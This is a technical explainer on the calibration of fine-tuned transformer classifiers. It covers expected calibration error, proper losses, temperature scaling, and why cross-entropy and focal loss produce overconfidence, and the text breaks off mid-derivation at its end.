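# How cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing and other training losses affect the calibration of fine-tuned transformer classifiers

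## Confidence, calibration and how they are measured

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Classifiers built from neural networks give every class a probability, and the probability of the class the network picks is its confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When a well-calibrated classifier makes a hundred predictions at 80% confidence, about eighty are right. A classifier that got only seventy right would be overconfident, and one that got ninety right would be underconfident.

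Calibration depends partly on the training loss, the formula that computes a penalty from a predicted distribution and the correct label. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average penalty. Since different formulas penalise the same probability differently, two networks can predict the same classes with quite different confidences.

### From a pre-trained encoder to a probability

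Text classifiers are usually built on a transformer, a neural network that takes in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers for each token from that token and its neighbours. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set out the method that practitioners still follow. In the first step, pre-training, an encoder (a transformer that outputs these vectors rather than new text) learns from unlabelled books and Wikipedia articles by guessing a random 15% of the tokens, most of them hidden. For classification, a special marker goes in front of every text, and the encoder's final vector at that position represents the whole text. A classification head, a single matrix with one row per class, multiplies this vector to give one raw score, or logit, per class. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of the task. In the smaller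 version of BERT the vector has 768 entries, so a three-class head adds 2,304 weights to a network of about 110 million. Fine-tuning changes all of them, so the loss affects the encoder as well as the head.

The softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Doubling them keeps their order but raises the top probability to 0.98. A network can therefore become more confident without changing any predictions, just by producing larger logits.

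Large generative models can also classify text from a written instruction alone. But *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found fine-tuned encoders to be the default choice for fixed-label classification in production, with equal or better accuracy at a tenth to a hundredth of the inference cost.

Confidence is often used to decide which cases a person should review. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects more than 200,000 descriptions of work injuries and illnesses a year and must assign each one a set of codes. Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, describes the fine-tuned transformer that has done much of this coding since 2021. In 2019 slides about an earlier model, the Bureau explains that it keeps the automatic code when confidence is above a threshold and uses the human code when it is below. Staff test several thresholds against expert answers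 to see which gives the best overall quality. *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling* simulated the same arrangement for two language models, with a counsellor taking the uncertain cases. One model's accuracy reached 100% once 53.58% of cases went to the counsellor. The other model was rarely uncertain, so only 20.56% of its cases went to review, and its accuracy improved little.

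If a confidence threshold is chosen by trial and error, the scores only need to rank cases sensibly from less to more certain. Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability and sets the threshold at 0.9, expecting at most one accepted case in ten to be wrong.

### Calibration and the expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Write Y for the true class, Ŷ for the predicted class and P̂ for the confidence. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

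$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

Nobody can check this directly on a finite test set, because confidence is a continuous quantity and any exact value of it may occur only once. The standard way round is to sort the predictions into M bins by confidence, usually ten to twenty of equal width, and to compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average absolute gap, with each bin B_m weighted by its share of the n predictions:

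$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 at confidence 0.95 and gets 54 right, an accuracy of 0.90. It makes the other 40 at confidence 0.70 and gets 30 right, an accuracy of 0.75. Each group is off by five points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 points. But the first group is overconfident and the second is underconfident. Someone who automated every case above 0.9 would expect three mistakes in the 60 and get six. Average confidence over all 100 predictions is 0.85 and overall accuracy is 0.84, so the signed gap is only one point. Because the ECE averages absolute gaps, it doesn't show whether confidence should be lowered, raised or, as here, lowered for some predictions and raised for others.

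A reliability diagram shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, with a bar or point for each bin, and perfect calibration is the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and bars above it indicate underconfidence, as Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) state in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*. Two surveys, Wang (2023), *Calibration in Deep Learning*, and Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), *Calibration of Neural Networks*, mistakenly reverse the two cases in their text. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues noted, so a bar far from the diagonal may represent only a handful of cases. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes a family of numerical indices with separate values for over- and underconfidence, though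 these tend to overestimate the true error.

### Where ECE misleads a comparison of losses

The first problem with ECE is that it depends on how predictions are binned. If the example above had used a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the two errors would have largely cancelled, giving an ECE of 1 point instead of 5. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, warned that such cancellation makes it hard to know whether a lower ECE reflects better calibration. Narrower bins reduce cancellation but hold fewer cases, which increases sampling error. In a perfectly calibrated bin of 100 predictions at 0.8, the observed accuracy will typically differ from 0.8 by about three points through sampling alone. Because ECE takes absolute values, these differences don't cancel across bins. Consistent with this, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found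 that the bias of binned ECE is worst for perfectly calibrated models. A difference of a point or so between two losses on a small test set may therefore be due entirely to sampling error. A different estimator would not fully solve the problem, since *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that no method can recover the true error from finite data without further assumptions.

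The effect of the number of bins on a ranking varies. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), which studied the confidence that language models state in words, found that moving from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE of GPT-5.2 by up to about 13% in relative terms. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that the order of calibration methods was the same with 20 bins as with 50. That result may not hold for text classifiers, because segmentation labels every pixel of an image and so probably puts far more predictions in each bin than a test set of a few thousand sentences does.

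Fine-tuned classifiers often make most of their predictions with confidence close to 1. Nixon and colleagues observed that the top one or two bins then contribute nearly all of the ECE, while uncertain predictions, for which a confidence score would be most useful, contribute little. A common fix is to set the bin boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. Mukhoti and colleagues report this measure, called AdaECE, alongside standard ECE, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found that bins with equal counts consistently gave more accurate estimates.

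ECE also depends on accuracy. If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, and since confidence cannot exceed 1, the ECE cannot exceed the error rate. A classifier that is right 98% of the time and always reports a confidence of 1 has an ECE of only 2 points, which looks excellent. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) gives the same warning about high-accuracy settings. Guo and colleagues saw this effect in 2017, when the only two of their datasets with an ECE below 1 point were those on which the networks had error rates of just 1.98% and 2.97%. Underconfidence can push ECE above the error rate. The same 98% classifier with an average confidence of 0.80 would have an ECE of at least 18 points. On easy tasks, a loss that produces underconfidence can therefore look far worse by ECE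 than one that produces the most extreme overconfidence possible.

ECE uses only the probability of the predicted class and pools all classes together. These choices can change which of two methods appears better calibrated. Nixon and colleagues compared two ways of correcting an image classifier on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. The uncorrected network had an ordinary ECE of 6.69 points, which the first method lowered to 1.47 and the second raised to 8.31. When they computed the error class by class, the second method had the lower error, at 15.61 against 18.10.

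The last and most basic weakness of ECE is that a predictor can score perfectly even when its confidences are uninformative. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a predictor that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. The same problem can arise without any loss of accuracy. If the confidence of each of the 100 predictions in the example is replaced with 0.84, their overall accuracy, the ECE drops from 5 points to zero, but the confidences no longer distinguish the safer group from the riskier one.

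### Proper losses, NLL and the Brier score

Two older measures do not fall for this trick. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. (As a training loss it goes by the name of cross-entropy.) The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

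$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_{i,k} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2$$

Some papers, including one by Ovadia and colleagues, divide the Brier score by the number of classes, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both proper losses, meaning that their expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Suppose a network cannot distinguish between 100 inputs, 80 of which are positive, so it gives them all the same probability q of being positive. Its average cross-entropy is −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q), which is 0.64 at q = 0.95, 0.59 at q = 0.6, and 0.50 at q = 0.8, the minimum. The Brier score is also lowest at q = 0.8. Absolute error is not proper. Its average, 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q, keeps falling until q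 reaches 1, so a network that minimised it would assign probability 1 to all 100 inputs, even though a fifth of them are negative.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, which is why the constant 0.84 could achieve a better ECE. The table gives three scores for the example, assuming the task has two classes.

| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE (points) | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
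| 0.95 and 0.70 (original) | 5 | 0.435 | 0.263 |
| 0.84 for every case | 0 | 0.440 | 0.269 |
| 0.90 and 0.75 (corrected) | 0 | 0.420 | 0.258 |

The miscalibrated original scores better than the constant on NLL and Brier score because it still separates the groups. Ovadia and colleagues decompose the Brier score as uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequencies, resolution measures how far the predictions tell cases apart, and reliability measures calibration error. For the original predictions, with "right" and "wrong" as the two outcomes, the sum is 0.2688 − 0.0108 + 0.0050 = 0.263. The constant removes the reliability term but also loses the resolution term, which is about twice as large.

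Calibration is only a small part of that total, though, and neither score can replace ECE. A loss that makes a network more accurate can lower its NLL and Brier score while making its calibration worse. The NLL penalty for a wrong prediction also grows without limit as confidence approaches 1, while the Brier penalty levels off. With two classes, raising the confidence of a wrong prediction from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases its contribution to the NLL sum from 4.6 to 9.2, but its Brier penalty only from 1.96 to 2.00. A few mislabelled test examples can therefore dominate an NLL comparison. Each measure also favours methods that optimise it. Vasilev and D'yakonov got their best NLL values from the corrections that minimise NLL, as they had expected. A comparison of losses is more reliable when several measures agree.

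### Temperature scaling and the choice of test data

The most common correction after training is temperature scaling. It divides all logits by a single number T before the softmax, and the user picks T to minimise NLL on held-out labelled data. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it; logits of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. The predicted classes stay the same because the order of the logits doesn't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that no other linear rescaling of the logits preserves the predicted classes in general. They also showed that fitting T fails if the held-out set contains no mistakes, because the best T then approaches zero and confidence approaches 1. Temperature scaling removes a general excess or shortage of confidence, so *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021)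 used it to compare models more fairly. A single T cannot correct both groups in the running example, because the first needs a T of about 1.34 and the second about 0.77.

Each of these measurements applies to a particular test set. An in-domain test set comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-domain set comes from a different one, such as product reviews for a model trained on film reviews, or blurred photographs for one trained on clean photographs. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested image networks on 80 distorted versions of their test images, using sixteen kinds of distortion at five strengths. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, gave a low ECE on clean and slightly distorted images, but the ECE rose markedly as the distortion grew. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network can pass an in-domain calibration check on average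 and still be underconfident near its training data and overconfident far from it. In-domain ECE barely reflects the overconfidence far from the training data, because few test cases lie there.

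## How cross-entropy makes classifiers overconfident

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, yet networks trained with it are often overconfident. All eleven cross-entropy networks that Mukhoti and colleagues tested in 2020 needed temperatures between 1.4 and 3.4 to lower their confidence to match their accuracy. Temperature scaling usually minimises cross-entropy too, but on held-out data, so the same loss produces lower confidence when it is minimised on new data than on the training data.

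### A gradient that never reaches zero

Take one training example whose true class is y. Substituting the softmax into the loss gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

and differentiating with respect to the logit of class k gives the predicted probability minus the label:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

Each training step thus pushes the logit of the true class up in proportion to 1 − p_y, and every other logit down in proportion to its probability. For the network in the first section, which could not distinguish between 100 inputs, 80 of them positive, these pushes cancel when the predicted probability q matches the 80% share of positives. At q = 0.8, each positive contributes −0.2 to the gradient and each negative +0.8, so the total is 80 × (−0.2) + 20 × 0.8 = 0.

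A network with enough parameters can distinguish all 100 inputs and give each one its own logits, so the gradients from positive and negative examples no longer cancel. Each example has a one-hot label, so its gradient is zero only if p_y is exactly 1, and a softmax with finite logits never outputs exactly 1. The loss is still proper, but minimizing it now means matching each example's own label, which gives one class probability 1, even though a new input of the same kind may have only an 80% chance of being positive.

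The loss can also be written in terms of the gaps between logits:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)}\Bigr)$$

Once the network classifies every training example correctly, all these gaps are positive, and the loss can fall further only if some of them grow. The simplest way to widen them all is to multiply every logit by the same number greater than 1. The table shows a three-class prediction before and after its logits are doubled, and then doubled again. The last column is calculated assuming that the first class is the true one in 80% of test cases and the second in the other 20%.

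| Logits | Confidence | Loss if the first class is true | Loss if the second class is true | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.61 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2.14 | 0.54 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.82 |

Test accuracy is 80% in every row. The first doubling helps on new data because a confidence of 0.67 was too low, but the second raises the average test loss from 0.54 to 0.82. For training examples that the network already classifies correctly, only the third column applies, so each doubling looks like an improvement.

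The logit gap grows more slowly as training continues, because the gradient on the true logit shrinks from 0.33 to 0.13 to 0.02 down the table. With two classes, the loss reaches 0.01 at a gap of 4.6 and 0.001 at a gap of 6.9. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed that when a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly, the weights of a logistic regression grow without limit, while their direction slowly approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin. A wider margin can make the classifier more accurate, so further training may help even while the validation loss rises.

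The size of the logits depends heavily on the loss. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that replacing cross-entropy with squared error reduced the average length of the logit vector from 11.5 to 0.78 in small networks trained by predictive coding, an alternative to the usual backpropagation.

### Overfitting the probabilities

The link between overconfidence and overfitting goes back to Guo and colleagues in 2017. They compared LeNet, a five-layer image network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. In other experiments, ECE grew when they made networks deeper or wider, or reduced weight decay (a penalty on large weights). More weight decay kept improving calibration well past the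 setting that gave the best accuracy, as one would expect if oversized logits were the problem. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation, and their finding that batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations inside the network) worsened calibration has no such simple explanation.

Their most informative evidence is a single training curve for a ResNet on CIFAR-100 over several hundred epochs, or passes through the training data. At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate, the size of each training step, by a factor of ten, and both test error and test NLL dropped immediately. NLL then rose while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting only in its probabilities, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

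To find which test examples the extra NLL came from, Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 350 epochs on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, and cut the learning rate at epochs 150 and 250. After epoch 150, both test NLL and test ECE rose. The NLL of correctly classified test examples kept falling, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones. The predicted distributions became more sharply peaked for both groups. The table above shows the same pattern, with larger logits lowering the loss on correct predictions and raising it on wrong ones. Mukhoti and colleagues proposed the same mechanism, noting that cross-entropy reaches its minimum only as the weights grow to infinity. The last layer's weights also eventually grew larger than those of networks trained with focal loss, which the next section covers.

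At the end of training, their ResNet-50 had an ECE of 4.35 points on CIFAR-10. An overconfident network's ECE can't exceed its error rate, which was 4.95% here, so the network was almost as overconfident as it could be. Its best temperature was 2.5, which means its logits were about two and a half times too large. On CIFAR-100, the same architecture had an ECE of 17.52 points and an error rate of 23.3%.

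Mukhoti and colleagues tried stopping training earlier by keeping the version of the cross-entropy network with the lowest ECE on validation data. This improved test ECE, but test error was significantly higher, because the later epochs in these networks worsened calibration while improving accuracy.

### When a proper loss does give calibration

Many large networks are not badly calibrated, so cross-entropy does not always have this effect. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two cases by whether a simple adjustment of the network's outputs would reduce the loss much further. If none would, the network is well calibrated, even if it has not found the true probabilities, which no real network does.

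For a two-class network, let g(x) be the logit of the positive class and f(x) the probability computed from it. An allowed adjustment κ changes a logit t to t + η(t), where η may move a logit by at most 4 and may not vary faster than t itself. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected cross-entropy that such an adjustment can achieve:

$$\mathrm{pGap}(g) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell\bigl(y, g(x)\bigr) - \inf_{\kappa}\, \mathbb{E}\,\ell\bigl(y, \kappa(g(x))\bigr)$$

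Błasiok and colleagues measure miscalibration with a smooth calibration error, smCE, which avoids bins. It is the largest average product of the prediction error y − f(x) and any function of the logit that stays between −1 and 1 and has a slope of at most ¼. It is zero only for a perfectly calibrated predictor. They prove that

$$2\,\mathrm{smCE}(g)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{pGap}(g) \;\le\; 4\,\mathrm{smCE}(g)$$

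so a small gap guarantees good calibration, and good calibration guarantees a small gap. In the first section's example, with "right" and "wrong" as the two outcomes, correcting both groups lowered NLL from 0.435 to 0.420. The gap is therefore 0.015, and the theorem puts smCE at no more than about 0.09. The actual value is 0.02, which shows how loose the bound can be.

Dividing logits by a temperature above 1 is an allowed adjustment if it moves no logit by more than 4. So if such scaling noticeably lowers the loss on new data, the network does not meet the condition.

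Logistic regression can also be miscalibrated, even with unlimited data. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with one input feature, where negatives are spread evenly from −3 to 1 and positives from −1 to 3. The true probability of a positive is 0 below −1, ½ between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. A logistic curve cannot follow these steps, and the best-fitting one is badly miscalibrated. A deep network could use a few of its layers to make the missing adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a well-trained deep network has probably already made any adjustment this simple that would lower its loss. They call one version of this argument, about what gradient descent finds by itself, informal and speculative.

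All of this concerns the expected loss on new data, whereas training minimises the loss on the training set. According to Błasiok and colleagues, that difference explains the conflicting observations. The image networks of Guo and Mukhoti fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so a low training loss was little evidence of a low loss on new data. Large language models see most of their pre-training text only once, which makes the two losses nearly equal. On this account, a large network becomes overconfident when it trains on few enough examples, for enough passes, to fit each label individually, and not because of its size alone.

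### What is different about fine-tuning

Fine-tuning combines a model from the second situation with a dataset from the first. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for 200 epochs on 45,000 images, with a starting learning rate of 0.1. By contrast, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, with a learning rate of 0.00005 on sets of multiple-choice questions, the smallest of which had 1,119 training questions. For fine-tuning they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

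Few epochs and small steps limit how much the logits grow, but pre-trained features and small datasets can increase their growth. Pre-trained features often separate the classes well from the start, so the model soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. After that, the loss falls mainly because the gaps between logits widen. Small datasets are also easy to fit completely. A classification head on BERT's 768-entry vector can by itself fit any labels for up to 768 examples, provided that their vectors are linearly independent. We can't tell from the gradient alone which effect is stronger.

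Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found that BERT and its successor RoBERTa were well calibrated in-domain after ordinary fine-tuning. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, tracked confidence step by step and reached a less favorable conclusion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and T5-base, which pairs an encoder with a text-generating decoder, on sentiment, topic and inference tasks. The models classified each input by filling in a masked word that stood for the class.

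Early in training, accuracy and confidence both rose, and ECE went up or down depending on which rose faster. Later, accuracy levelled off while confidence kept rising, so ECE rose too. Adding trainable parameters or using a larger model had a similar effect once the model could already do the task well. On a task where accuracy had stopped improving, using a larger T5 mainly increased confidence.

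After ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, T5 was right 86.50% of the time with an average confidence of 94.85%. This gap of about eight points shows overconfidence. RoBERTa had an accuracy of 85.90% and an average confidence of 96.24%. Chen and colleagues put most weight on the average confidence in wrong predictions, which was 84.12% for T5 and rose throughout training. That figure shows that confidence did little to distinguish errors from correct predictions. It is weaker evidence of overconfidence, because the constant confidence of 0.84 in the first section was also 84% for mistakes, yet it was perfectly calibrated.

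Both problems were much worse out of domain. On ANLI, a set of inference examples that people wrote to fool models, the same T5 got 31.31% right with an average confidence of 85.58%, and was slightly more confident when wrong than when right. Chen and colleagues explained Desai and Durrett's low in-domain ECE as the result of high accuracy combined with uniformly high confidence.

### Confidence growth in newer language models

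Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found the same divergence in a much larger model, Llama3-8B. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, they sorted the training questions of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, by whether the model could already answer them. When they fine-tuned it on questions it could answer, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. When they fine-tuned it on questions it could not answer, accuracy and confidence rose together. Adding even one known question for every four unknown ones made calibration worse.

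The gradient of cross-entropy may explain why training on questions the model already answers correctly can make it overconfident. On those questions, training can only widen the gap between the correct answer's score and the others, whereas on questions the model gets wrong, it must first change the answer. But leaving out known questions doesn't reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, but got worse on OpenBookQA.

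Xie and colleagues found that the later steps add little accuracy. On SciQ, another set of science questions, further fine-tuning raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 93.00% to 93.40%, or four more correct answers out of 1,000, while its ECE more than doubled, from 2.82 to 6.33 points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose more, from 95.30% to 96.70%, and its ECE rose only from 2.37 to 3.14 points.

The ECE of the final models was again close to the ceiling set by their error rate. On ARC-Challenge, which had only 1,119 training questions, Llama3-8B finished with an ECE of 17.24 points and an error rate of 18.69%, so it must have given almost every answer, right or wrong, with a confidence near 1. A small learning rate and a method that leaves the original weights unchanged did not prevent this overconfidence.

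Cross-entropy fine-tuning does not always make a model overconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the language model Mistral-7B on question answering. The pre-trained version and one fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with a proper loss, were better calibrated than a third version, which was further trained on human preferences with a loss that is not proper. This fits the argument of Błasiok and colleagues, although the preference-trained version also differed from the others in its training data.

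Any comparison between losses therefore has to account for the number of epochs. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned language models for ten epochs and checked several confidence scores after each epoch. A score's quality could drop sharply from one epoch to the next, and the score that worked best after the first few epochs was not always the best later.

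## Focal loss and the claim that it regularises entropy

Once a network classifies its training examples correctly, it can lower its cross-entropy further only by becoming more confident. Extra confidence lowers focal loss much less, because focal loss shrinks the loss on examples whose true class already has a high probability. This makes it an obvious candidate for reducing overconfidence, although it was designed for another purpose.

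### A loss designed for object detection

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, wanted to train networks that find the objects in a photograph in a single pass. Such a network classifies about 100,000 locations per image, and background can outnumber objects by a thousand to one. Most background locations are easy, but their small losses add up. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as p, the probability of the true class, approaches 1:

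$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\log p, \qquad \gamma \ge 0$$

Focal loss with γ = 0 is cross-entropy. Suppose a network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.99 at each of 100,000 background locations and 0.1 at each of 100 objects. Under cross-entropy, the background contributes about 1,005 to the total loss and the objects about 230. Under focal loss with γ = 2, the background contributes about 0.1 and the objects about 187, so the objects dominate training.

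Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best for detection. With this value, the loss of an example with p = 0.9 is 100 times smaller than under cross-entropy, while the loss of an example with p below 0.5 is at most four times smaller. They described focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, which gives less weight to examples with large errors because these may be outliers. A mislabelled training example therefore keeps nearly all its weight under focal loss. They found that other formulas with a similar shape worked equally well. They aimed for accurate detection and did not study calibration.

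In 2020, Mukhoti and colleagues proposed focal loss as a remedy for miscalibration. They used an inequality to argue that it raises the entropy of the predicted distribution, which would make the network less confident. Later papers repeated this explanation. For example, Patra, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues cite the same inequality in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (2022) to explain why focal loss reduces overconfidence, but they warn that focal loss alone can leave a network underconfident.

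### Deriving the entropy bound

The argument uses a general form of focal loss, in which the target is a distribution q over the classes and the network predicts a distribution p:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} (1-p_k)^{\gamma}\, q_k \log p_k$$

One-hot labels are a special case. Bernoulli's inequality states that (1 − p_k)^γ is at least 1 − γp_k when γ is at least 1. Since −q_k log p_k is never negative, substituting the smaller factor can only lower the sum:

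$$\mathcal{L}_f \;\ge\; -\sum_k q_k \log p_k \;-\; \gamma \sum_k q_k \,(-p_k \log p_k)$$

The first sum is the cross-entropy. The second looks like the entropy of the prediction, H[p] = −Σ p_k log p_k, except that each term has a weight q_k. No weight exceeds 1 and no term is negative, so this sum is at most H[p]. (The published proof uses Hölder's inequality for this step.) Replacing it with H[p] subtracts at least as much, which gives

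$$\mathcal{L}_f \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \gamma H[p]$$

Cross-entropy is equal to KL(q‖p) + H[q]. The KL divergence, KL(q‖p), measures how far the prediction is from the target and is zero only when they are equal. The target's own entropy, H[q], does not depend on the network. The result is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_f \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + H[q] - \gamma H[p]$$

Mukhoti and colleagues concluded that minimising focal loss minimises the KL divergence while increasing the entropy of the prediction, and that γ sets the strength of the entropy term. On this reading, focal loss is cross-entropy with a built-in penalty on confident predictions.

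The proof needs γ to be at least 1 because it uses Bernoulli's inequality, (1 − p)^γ ≥ 1 − γp, which reverses when γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5 and p = 0.5, for example, the left side is 0.71 and the right side is 0.75. *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss* (Kimura and Naganuma, 2024) also cites Bernoulli's inequality but states the bound for all γ ≥ 0, so its proof does not cover values between 0 and 1.

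### What the bound does not show

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't prove that minimising focal loss raises entropy. A function can lie above another everywhere and still have its minimum at a different point. The table compares the loss with its bounds for two classes, a one-hot label and γ = 2. The third column gives the tighter bound obtained before the last step of the derivation.

| Probability of the true class | Focal loss | Bound after Bernoulli's inequality | Bound with the full entropy |
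|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.000 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.032 | −0.143 | −0.865 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | −0.084 | −0.545 |
| 0.99 | 0.000001 | −0.010 | −0.102 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.5 the loss is 0.17 and the bound is −0.69, so the bound is very loose. The bound, cross-entropy minus twice the entropy, is lowest at a p of about 0.68, so a network that minimised it would settle there, whereas the focal loss keeps falling until p = 1. Even if the focal loss were zero, the bound would only have to be zero or less, which is true for every p from about 0.3 to 1.

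With a one-hot label, all the weights q_k are zero except the true class's, so the only part of the entropy left after the Bernoulli step is −p log p for that class, as Mukhoti and colleagues point out. Focal loss therefore does not depend on how the remaining probability is spread. If the true class out of three has a probability of 0.7, the other two could have 0.3 and 0, or 0.15 each. The entropy is 0.61 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, but the focal loss is the same. An explicit entropy penalty would favour the more even split.

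The most serious objection is that focal loss and cross-entropy have the same optimum, with zero entropy, when a network can fit every training label. Both factors of the focal loss, (1 − p)^γ and −log p, fall to zero as p approaches 1, so the loss is lowest at p = 1. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that with one-hot labels, minimising focal loss makes the prediction equal to the label. If the two losses produce different confidences on data the network can fit, the cause must be the path that training takes or the point at which it stops.

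The entropy claim is much stronger when a network cannot fit every label. In the earlier example of 100 indistinguishable inputs, 80 of them positive, cross-entropy gives a prediction of 0.8. Focal loss is not a proper loss, and Komisarenko and Kull (2024) calculated in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* that its minimum with γ = 2 is at about 0.62. This lower prediction raises the prediction's entropy from 0.50 to 0.66.

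Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026), in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy*, compared the true class distribution with the prediction that minimises the expected focal loss. They proved that with two classes, the prediction never has lower entropy than the true distribution. With more classes, they proved the same provided that no class is so rare that focal loss pushes its predicted probability below its true value. They conjecture that three classes always meet this condition, and give a four-class example that does not. The condition is met once γ is high enough for the rarest class.

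They also replaced the inequality with an exact identity. In the notation used above, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\tilde p) + H[q] - h_\gamma(p), \qquad h_\gamma(p) = \log \sum_k p_k^{(1-p_k)^{\gamma}}$$

where p̃ is the prediction after raising each p_k to the power (1 − p_k)^γ and rescaling the results to sum to one. At p = 0.5 with two classes and γ = 2, the KL term is 0.693 and h is 0.520, and their difference is the true loss of 0.173. The entropy bound subtracts 1.386 instead of 0.520. Focal loss does therefore contain a term that resembles an entropy bonus, but it is a different function from γH[p], and the KL term compares the label with an altered version of the prediction.

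To check the theory in practice, Shah and colleagues reduced MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 16 possible inputs and trained a network to tell whether the digit was a 1. With γ = 1, its outputs differed from the predicted minimiser by at most 0.017. Because each input covered many different images, the network could not fit each label separately, unlike the large image networks whose overconfidence prompted the interest in focal loss. Mukhoti and colleagues trained one such network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with each loss and found that the entropy of its predictions on misclassified test images was consistently but only marginally higher under focal loss.

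### How focal loss slows the growth of the logits

A second explanation from Mukhoti and colleagues concerns the size of the training steps, and it does not need the entropy bound. Differentiating the focal loss with respect to p gives the derivative of cross-entropy, −1/p, multiplied by

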